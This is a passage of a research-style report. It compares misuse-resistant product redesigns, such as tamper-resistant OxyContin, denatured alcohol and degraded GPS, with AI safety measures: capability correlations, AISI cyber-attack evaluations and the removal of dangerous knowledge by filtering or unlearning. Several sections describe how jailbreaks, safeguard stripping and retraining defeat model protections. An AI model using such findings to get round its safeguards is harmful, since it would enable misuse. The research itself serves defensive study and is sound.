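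Critics of this explanation, including Compton and colleagues in a 2016 review, point out that heroin use was rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had increased slightly since 2007, but reply that this cannot explain such a sharp change in 2010. A small survey supports them. Of 153 former OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third had switched to heroin.

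The later findings are worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent on opioids. Supporters of the new pill had hoped it would eventually save lives because fewer people would start misusing opioids. First-time admissions for heroin treatment had instead increased in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. New cases of OxyContin misuse among people aged 12 to 21 fell by half between 2010 and 2012, according to a study cited in *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, but misuse of other prescription opioids did not show the same decline.

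Powell and Pacula also found that deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids rose most in those states, starting in 2013. They argue that the redesign sent many new customers to illegal dealers, who later supplied cheaper, deadlier drugs and also mixed fentanyl into cocaine. They estimate that the redesign raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, when it more than doubled the rate.

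The 2017 figure is much less certain than the finding about heroin. It compares the United States with an imaginary country in which nobody had misused OxyContin, but every real state had some misuse, and Powell and Pacula warn about extrapolating so far. Fentanyl also spread first in the eastern states, partly because dealers there sold heroin as a powder, and some of the states with the most OxyContin misuse were in the east. Some of the effect attributed to the pill may therefore be due to geography.

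In September 2020 a panel of FDA advisers voted 20 to 7 that reformulated OxyContin had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But the panel saw no clear evidence that the new pill had reduced overdoses or deaths, as The Durango Herald's *Experts* (2020) reports. Both findings can be true because people can stop crushing one drug and still die from swallowing too much of it or from taking another.

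Crushable long-acting oxycodone never fully disappeared in Canada. After a tamper-deterrent pill arrived in 2012, pharmacies dispensed 44.6% less long-acting oxycodone over the next four years, according to *Trends and uptake of new formulations of controlled‐release oxycodone in Canada*. But Canada allowed other companies to sell unprotected copies, and by April 2016 these made up 55% of the tablets dispensed in Quebec. Some Canadians wanted the government to make tamper-deterrent pills compulsory, but *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* notes the objection that most of the country's opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting pills.

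Substitution caused harm, but the old pill was not safe either. Overdose deaths from prescription opioids had nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. The redesign made OxyContin less attractive to people who were already dependent on opioids, but it did not treat their dependence.

### Alcohol, fertiliser, satellites and graphics cards

Governments have long required manufacturers to make industrial alcohol undrinkable, so that industry can buy it without paying the liquor tax. The United States adopted this system, called denaturing, in 1906. Factories lost little, because small amounts of a foul-tasting or poisonous additive seldom matter in a solvent or fuel. Drinkers had no strong reason to remove the additive while they could buy ordinary liquor.

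Prohibition, which banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, left drinkers without a lawful alternative to industrial alcohol. Bootleggers stole large quantities of it and paid chemists to clean it. The government responded with formulas that were harder to clean, and from 1927 it required more methanol, which can blind or kill. People kept drinking the alcohol, often without knowing where it came from. New York City's chief medical examiner, Charles Norris, held the government morally responsible for the deaths, saying it knew that people would drink the poison. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League answered that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was committing suicide. Nobody kept a reliable count of the deaths nationwide. Writers often give a figure of 10,000, but some of the victims drank methanol from other sources. After repeal, denatured alcohol became an ordinary industrial product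 again, and many countries now add intensely bitter substances to it so that people spit it out.

Ammonium nitrate is a valuable fertiliser that bombers have used as an explosive. In 1972 the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted the concentrated form, and farmers switched to a version diluted with ground limestone. It contains less nitrogen, so a farmer needs about a quarter more for the same field. The Irish Republican Army learned to use the diluted version and kept making large bombs for more than two decades. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but insurgents obtained the diluted kind from Pakistan, and bombings increased over the following year. Honeywell and the US government's Sandia National Laboratories have each announced a fertiliser that they described as much harder to detonate, but neither has replaced the ordinary kinds.

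In 1990, the US military began adding deliberate errors to the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS). A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while soldiers with the right equipment could remove the errors. The restriction failed because all receivers in the same area had nearly the same error, so a ground station at a known position could measure it and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers.

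Lawful users of GPS needed corrections to the deliberately degraded civilian signal, since an error of 100 metres can put a ship on the rocks. The US Coast Guard therefore built a network of stations that corrected the signal, so one part of the government was undoing the work of another. The armed forces had suspended the errors during the 1991 Gulf War because they had too few military receivers and many soldiers were carrying civilian ones. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, by which time the military could deny the civilian signal within a chosen region instead. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the ability to degrade the signal in this way.

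In February 2021 the chip company Nvidia tried to stop cryptocurrency miners from buying up its scarce graphics cards. Mining was legal, so it was "misuse" only to Nvidia and its gaming customers. Software on a new card detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and halved their speed without slowing games. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a version of the software without the limit. The company extended a stronger limit to other cards, but by May 2022 mining programs could run on them at full speed. The limit became unnecessary that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

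### What the durable changes share

| Redesign | Performance lost by lawful users | Effort to undo it | Substitutes for misusers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEU in research reactors | Small where reactors converted; still an obstacle for the most powerful | Very high; usually needs an enrichment plant | HEU at unconverted reactors | Lasting but incomplete |
| OxyContin that resists crushing | Very little | High for most users | Heroin, later fentanyl | Less misuse of the product, no fewer deaths |
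| Denatured alcohol | Little | Moderate | Legal drink, except under Prohibition | Lasting, with many poisonings under Prohibition |
| Diluted fertiliser | About a quarter more to spread | Manageable for an organised group | Smuggled fertiliser and other explosives | Bombings continued |
| Degraded GPS | Large | Low; one station serves a whole area | Russia's satellites | Ended in 2000 |
| Mining limit on graphics cards | None for gamers | Low once someone had written the software | Older cards and rival brands | Defeated in about 15 months |

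Conversion to low-enriched uranium and denatured alcohol have lasted longest. In both, a misuser has to reverse a physical change separately in every batch. Undoing the deliberate GPS errors or the mining limit on graphics cards took skill only once, because the first people to do it could easily share the result with everyone else. This difference explains the failures better than lost performance does, because both restrictions failed even though GPS users lost a great deal of performance and gamers lost none.

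During Prohibition, bootleggers cleaned denatured alcohol even though they had to repeat the work for every batch, because the ban on drink had made the product so profitable. The Irish Republican Army was similarly willing to do a lot of work on each bomb. A physical change to a product therefore lasts only if undoing it is more work than it is worth to the people who want to, and a change in the law can alter that balance overnight.

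OxyContin does not fit the pattern either, because deaths did not fall even though few users undid the change and the new pill stayed on the market. Drinkers have little reason to misuse denatured industrial alcohol when they can legally buy safer liquor, but OxyContin users who switched to heroin were taking a more dangerous drug, which defeated the purpose of the new pill. A regulator therefore needs to know what misusers will turn to, and how harmful it is, before approving a redesign. Some of this was foreseeable in 2010, since Evans and colleagues found the largest increases in heroin deaths in states where heroin was already established.

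A redesign also has to displace the original product, which is easier when few suppliers control it. Purdue could replace every new shipment of OxyContin in the United States within days because it was the only legal manufacturer. American and Russian control over reactor fuel also helped, although it gave no one outside Russia much influence over Russia's own reactors. Other sellers can keep a more easily misused version available, as happened with unprotected generic pills in Canada and smuggled fertiliser in Afghanistan.

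## Do dangerous AI capabilities rise with general capability?

A research reactor can be converted to low-enriched fuel because it can do its job without weapons-usable material. An AI developer could redesign a model in a similar way only if the model's dangerous abilities were distinct from its useful ones, and they may not be. One hypothesis is that skill at a dangerous task is general skill applied to a harmful end. A model that reads code closely and can carry out a long plan would then be good at breaking into computers, even if no one had taught it to. If this is right, a rule could not separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones within the model, so governments would have to restrict capable models as a whole, or control who uses them and for what.

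### How researchers test the hypothesis

Researchers give many models the same tests and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. They often report a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. When most tests correlate, principal component analysis can summarise the scores as a few weighted averages, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If it captures most of the variation, the tests share a common factor, which researchers usually interpret as general capability. Psychologists study general intelligence in people similarly. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities and not simply the number of abilities.

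*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variation in language models' scores on standard tests. The first was general capability, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extended the method to dangerous knowledge in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a general capability score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary tests, then compared it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The published figures are negative because the researchers counted ignorance as the safer result. Scores on a test of graduate-level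 science correlated with general capability at 0.78, less closely than hazardous biology knowledge did.

These correlations could arise simply because developers train larger models on more text about every subject. Ren and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge also correlated with the amount of training computation, at 0.83 to 0.91. If two skills each correlate at 0.9 with computation and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Correlations as high as those for the weapons questions could therefore occur even if neither skill depended on the other.

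Willingness to help with harm is less closely tied to general capability than the ability to help. In the same study, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, but the correlations were weak. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and a model's tendency to behave safely. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from under 40% to over 90% among the models with the most hazardous biological knowledge. A developer can evidently make a knowledgeable model refuse, but the model still has the knowledge if someone gets past its refusals.

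### What the newer data add

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 tests into a single capabilities index. In a smaller set of tests, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. Tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, correlated at 0.79, and tests from different categories at 0.68. If models' skills were largely separate, tests from different categories should correlate far less than tests in the same category. However, Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, which inflates the correlations.

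Models can have several distinct abilities even when a single index summarizes their performance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured only about half the variation in its data. A weaker second component distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these were versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding. The number of components also depends on which models and tests researchers choose. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found three factors and another that found only one.

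Epoch describes two worlds that could produce the same data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. The difference matters for restriction because a developer in the contingent world could decline to pay for a dangerous skill. Epoch considers the second component in the data weak evidence for the contingent world.

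### Cyber skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks without human help. Its simulation "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
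|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2, and 3 in later testing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 |

Ten attempts measure a success rate only roughly, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the models in the table are all general-purpose, and a harder test gave a much clearer result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network in which the designers had not deliberately placed any route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

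The Zero Energy network was easier to attack than many real ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than intended. These limits matter for estimating the risk to a real company, but less for comparing models that faced the same conditions.

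Whether such results support the hypothesis depends on how the models acquired their hacking skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at repairing software. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects instead that Anthropic rewarded the model for success at cyber tasks during training. Outsiders cannot check either account, because the training process is secret. OpenAI, by contrast, said when it announced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 that this was the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. The Astra results therefore do not show that models acquire hacking skill without being trained for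 it.

Claude Opus 5 is a better test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks, and that any cyber skill it has probably reflects gains in general capability. The card compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of open-source targets on which the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
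| Targets on which it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working attacks on Firefox code in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

Opus 5 produced about six times as many working Firefox attacks as Opus 4.8, as expected if dangerous capabilities rise with general capability. But it remained well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, even though the two were equally good at finding flaws and comparable on many general tests. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it created this gap deliberately by not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks.

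That explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills either. Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5 differently, or it may not count closely related training as explicit. Size may also explain the difference, since thezvi notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is a larger model than Opus. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them, so a regulator would want a model to be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 5 shows that such a gap is possible, but it still produced 131 working attacks, so the gap was not wide enough to make the model safe.

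Mythos Preview also differed from earlier models more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months). Its lead in finding flaws was less clear. Companies reported many more flaws after its release, but they had also started spending much more to find them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data.

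Anthropic also tried to limit cyber skill directly while training Claude Opus 4.7, when it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", according to ITPro. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the experiment lowered Opus 4.7's score without results for a version trained normally.

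### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

General models have also become good at written tests of laboratory biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored about 44%. In ProtocolQA, another test, test-takers must say how to correct an error in a laboratory procedure. Such questions are meant to test know-how that textbooks leave out.

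*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, tested whether this ability helps people with little laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models, then had them attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. The main outcome was how many completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

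So few participants succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later pooled analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered novices slightly or helped them a great deal. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. It is good evidence against the claim that models with high test scores in 2025 had already turned novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that AI gives no help.

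A model can score well on a test without being much practical help to a novice, because test questions are clear and include all the relevant details. In practice, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and recognise a bad answer. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which people can't learn by reading instructions. Cyber tests are closer to the real activity because a model can carry out the attack itself instead of advising a person. Rising test scores are therefore better evidence of rising danger for cyber attacks than for biology.

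Anthropic also considers evidence besides test scores. Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's automated chemical and biological tests, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field.

### Specialised models

Some AI systems do not fit the hypothesis that dangerous capabilities rise with general capability. A model that designs proteins or predicts the effects of genetic changes may outperform any general model at that task but be unable to write an email. Wittmann and colleagues used specialized tools like these to disguise proteins of concern from DNA screening. The danger of such tools depends on what they were built to do and has little to do with their general capability, so an index of general capability could miss them.

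A government could restrict a specialised biological model without affecting anyone who uses AI for writing or programming. But the restriction would not separate good from bad uses within biology. In 2022, researchers at a small drug-discovery company reported that a model they used to steer away from toxic molecules could equally well be used to look for them. Restricting such a model would hinder fewer people than restricting a general one, but they would include people developing medicines.

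The boundary between general and specialised models is also becoming less clear. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, a general model, included RNA sequence design and protein design, tasks that specialised systems used to do. General models can also operate specialised ones as tools, which could give untrained users access to both.

### What a correlation cannot show

Hazardous and general skills in AI models might rise together because both depend on the developer's budget, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both depend on age. If so, reducing a model's hazardous skills would not necessarily reduce its general ones. Even a perfect correlation across all existing models would only describe models trained on nearly everything, not models trained without hazardous material.

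Ren and colleagues' figures for biology and cybersecurity are almost identical, at 0.88 and 0.86, but may have different causes. Answering a question about a particular pathogen may depend on facts from a limited number of documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data. Attacking a network relies on the same reading, debugging and planning as ordinary programming. If so, a developer could remove much of the biology ability with little other loss, but removing the ability to attack networks would make the model worse at programming. To find out, researchers have to remove an ability from a model and measure what else it loses.

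## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from AI models

Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from language models in three main ways. They keep the relevant text out of the training data, try to erase the knowledge from a finished model, or train the model so that the knowledge collects in one part, which they then delete.

All three depend on how a model learns. A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors.

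Data filtering removes text on a dangerous topic before training. Developers collect examples of such text and build a filter that recognises similar text. They run it over all the training data, delete what it flags, and train a model from scratch on the rest. If the filter missed something important, they have to start again.

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it costs far less. Engineers assemble a "forget set" of dangerous text and a "retain set" of harmless text. They then train the model a little further to disrupt how it handles the forget set while preserving how it handles the retain set.

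Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024 as a method to use during training. The gradient is how much, and in which direction, to adjust each parameter in response to an example. Developers reserve a small share of the parameters for the dangerous topic and use examples on that topic to adjust only those parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

### The WMDP test and the first unlearning results

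In 2024 Li, Pan and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which became the usual test for this research. They chose its 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. A fall from 60% to 40% therefore means the model has lost more than half of the knowledge that the test can detect.

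The same team introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes a model's internal response to dangerous text towards a random pattern while keeping its response to harmless text the same. In a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The overall score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only one percentage point, but scores on its virology and computer security sections fell much more.

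Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that a small amount of further training restored most of the dangerous knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The parameters still held the knowledge, and unlearning had mostly made it harder to reach. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify their parameters, and the developer cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded.

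### Training without the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether keeping dangerous material out of a model's training would make it harder to teach to the model later. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first approved any document containing fewer than two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which cleared about 92% of documents with almost no computation. A classifier, a small model trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, then checked the rest and removed those it rated as dangerous. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even in the most demanding version.

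Some WMDP questions were poor measures of knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology section. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25% in both formats.

| Training data | Threat-related biology, four options shown | Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
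|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering removed roughly half of the above-chance score in the first format and nearly all of it in the second. The remaining score in the first format may partly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

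The filtered models also resisted retraining much better than unlearned ones. When the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related biology, over 10,000 steps, they were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless data, as a company might do to adapt a model to its own documents, quickly weakened those added safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

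O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be the scarcer resource. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its data and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much protection this scarcity gives.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The company described this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the model's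 useful abilities. But the unfiltered model had scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment could not show much about removing extensive knowledge.

### Confining a topic to part of the model

A filter must sort a very large amount of text accurately. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less strict setting would spare more useful text but let more dangerous text through.

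Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, developed a version of gradient routing that works better when some text is mislabelled. They label the training text as dangerous, harmless or uncertain. Training on dangerous text can change only the reserved parameters. They switch those parameters off when the model trains on text labelled harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Training on uncertain text can change any parameter. In practice, dangerous text that isn't labelled as dangerous still changes mainly the reserved parameters, because these already respond to the topic.

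In the first experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the topic to remove. When they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, filtering quickly became less effective, while the new method declined more slowly. However, the new method also made the model somewhat worse at English.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For any given loss of other knowledge, their method removed more biology than filtering did, but training took about 6% more computation. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of retraining after their method, 13 million after RMU, 85 million after filtering out only biology articles, and 92 million after also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The new method was therefore about as durable as strict filtering,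 and its main advantage was that it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

Since developers delete the reserved parameters only at the end, one training run could also produce two models, a complete one for approved researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the method from knowledge to behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. When a detector spots an unwanted behaviour, the resulting training update changes only a removable component of the model.

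### The 2026 results

When only a few sentences in a document are dangerous, deleting the whole document also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

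Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical examinations and showed no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and did not start refusing ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think it learned to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

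In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much retraining on medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for their largest model, which had 1.03 billion parameters.

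| Method | Retraining needed (million tokens) | Multiple of document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 | 20.4 |

Suppression was the most durable method, and its advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But all the methods eventually failed, and even 2.09 million tokens was only 0.01% of the model's original training text.

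In these experiments, removal during training lasted longer than unlearning afterwards, but how long it lasted varied widely. Filtering withstood about 85 million tokens of retraining in the Wikipedia experiment and about 100,000 in this one. The two studies removed different subjects and compared their models with different baselines, so a regulator could not use either to set a safety margin. Token filtering was almost nine times as durable as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, but only about twice as durable in Glarou and Jaggi's, which was smaller and used different filter settings.

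### Knowledge supplied later

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they could read the summary. A search tool could have the same effect by finding the text.

Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented the models from using the supplied text. It works well alongside filtering because the two have different weaknesses. However, every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers used several forms of attack together.

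How much this limit matters depends on what is available to read. If a person can find the dangerous information with a search engine, the model adds less. But a capable model may explain a difficult paper or combine several, which a search engine cannot do. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the limit for models that run only on a company's own computers, since the company could give trusted users access to a specialised database and withhold it from others.

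Filtering also works less well on behaviour than on facts. Models trained without abusive text have sometimes been easier to prompt into producing it, possibly because they had not learned to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost any text.

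The researchers also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat-related test. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

Most public models rely on refusal training, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found them comparable in biological capability to the leading closed models. Guerra called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". She added that information is only one small step towards an attack, which would also require materials, laboratory work and a means of release.

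RAND's result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance* because the two concern different safeguards. Guerra's team removed safeguards that make a model refuse, whereas someone who retrains a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge. A test that only counts refusals cannot distinguish these cases, since both models may give the same answer. A regulator would need to know how a model performs after experts have tried to remove its safeguards.

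Guerra is unsure whether anyone will ever build fully tamper-resistant safeguards, and recommends several layers of defence, including DNA screening and real-time monitoring to detect misuse early. She also wants legitimate scientists to have managed access to powerful tools.

### Damage to harmless uses

Claims that removal leaves useful abilities intact depend on what the researchers count as useful. O'Brien and colleagues measured ordinary biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, and left out those on virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the threat-related test. Their results therefore show that a filtered model can still help a biology student, but not that it can help a virologist, who probably loses the most. In the medical experiments, too, performance fell more in biology than in more distant subjects.

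In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested whether AI models can unlearn the harmful uses of a concept while keeping the harmless ones. They collected 2,583 pairs of texts about 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). In each pair, one text uses the concept harmfully and the other harmlessly. They trained four models on both kinds of text, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful uses. Another AI model rated the harmfulness of the answers to harmful questions and the helpfulness of the answers to harmless ones. Separation is the helpfulness rating minus the harmfulness rating.

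The results for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, include two comparison models. One was never trained on the harmful texts, and the other was trained to refuse the harmful questions.

| Treatment | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both kinds of text | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unlearning by SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
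| Unlearning by UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Unlearning by RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Never saw the harmful texts | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the harmful text badly, nearly eliminated harmful answers but also destroyed most of the model's helpfulness. RMU was better at reducing harmful answers while preserving helpfulness, but it achieved only half the separation of the model that had never seen the harmful texts. The refusal-trained model also outperformed every unlearning method, although this test did not check whether the knowledge was still there. In another family of models, RMU improved with size, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion.

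How well the unlearning methods separated a concept's harmful uses from its harmless ones depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. In Llama, all four methods worked best on encryption, social engineering and telecommunications, and did badly on automation. The benchmark covers moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation but not explicit bioterrorism, so its scores cannot be applied directly to weapons knowledge. An older AI model wrote the harmful texts and a newer one wrote the harmless ones, so differences in style may also have made the pairs easier to separate.

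### Genome models

Some AI models learn from DNA instead of text. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released one called Evo 2 in 2025. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all branches of life, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses may help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

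This exclusion follows a boundary that biologists already use, so it is much easier to apply than a filter for dangerous text. It initially worked as intended. The developers found that Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses only about as accurately as guessing would. A valuable use remained possible, since scientists at the institute and Stanford University still used Evo models to design working viruses that attack bacteria.

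Later studies found the exclusion less secure. Black and colleagues (2025) showed that further training on viral genomes restored some of the missing ability, although the model still did only slightly better than chance on one important prediction task. *GeneBreaker* (2025) reported that Evo 2 could sometimes produce sequences resembling human viruses even without retraining. A sequence that resembles a virus in a computer comparison may not work in a cell, so both results are better evidence that the exclusion is incomplete than that the model is dangerous.

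Data scarcity is also less of a safeguard for genome models than for text models. Scientists share viral genomes widely because surveillance and vaccine research depend on them. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want access controls on the most sensitive new data, which would restrict the laboratories that supply the data rather than the model.

### Why biology may be easier to remove than hacking

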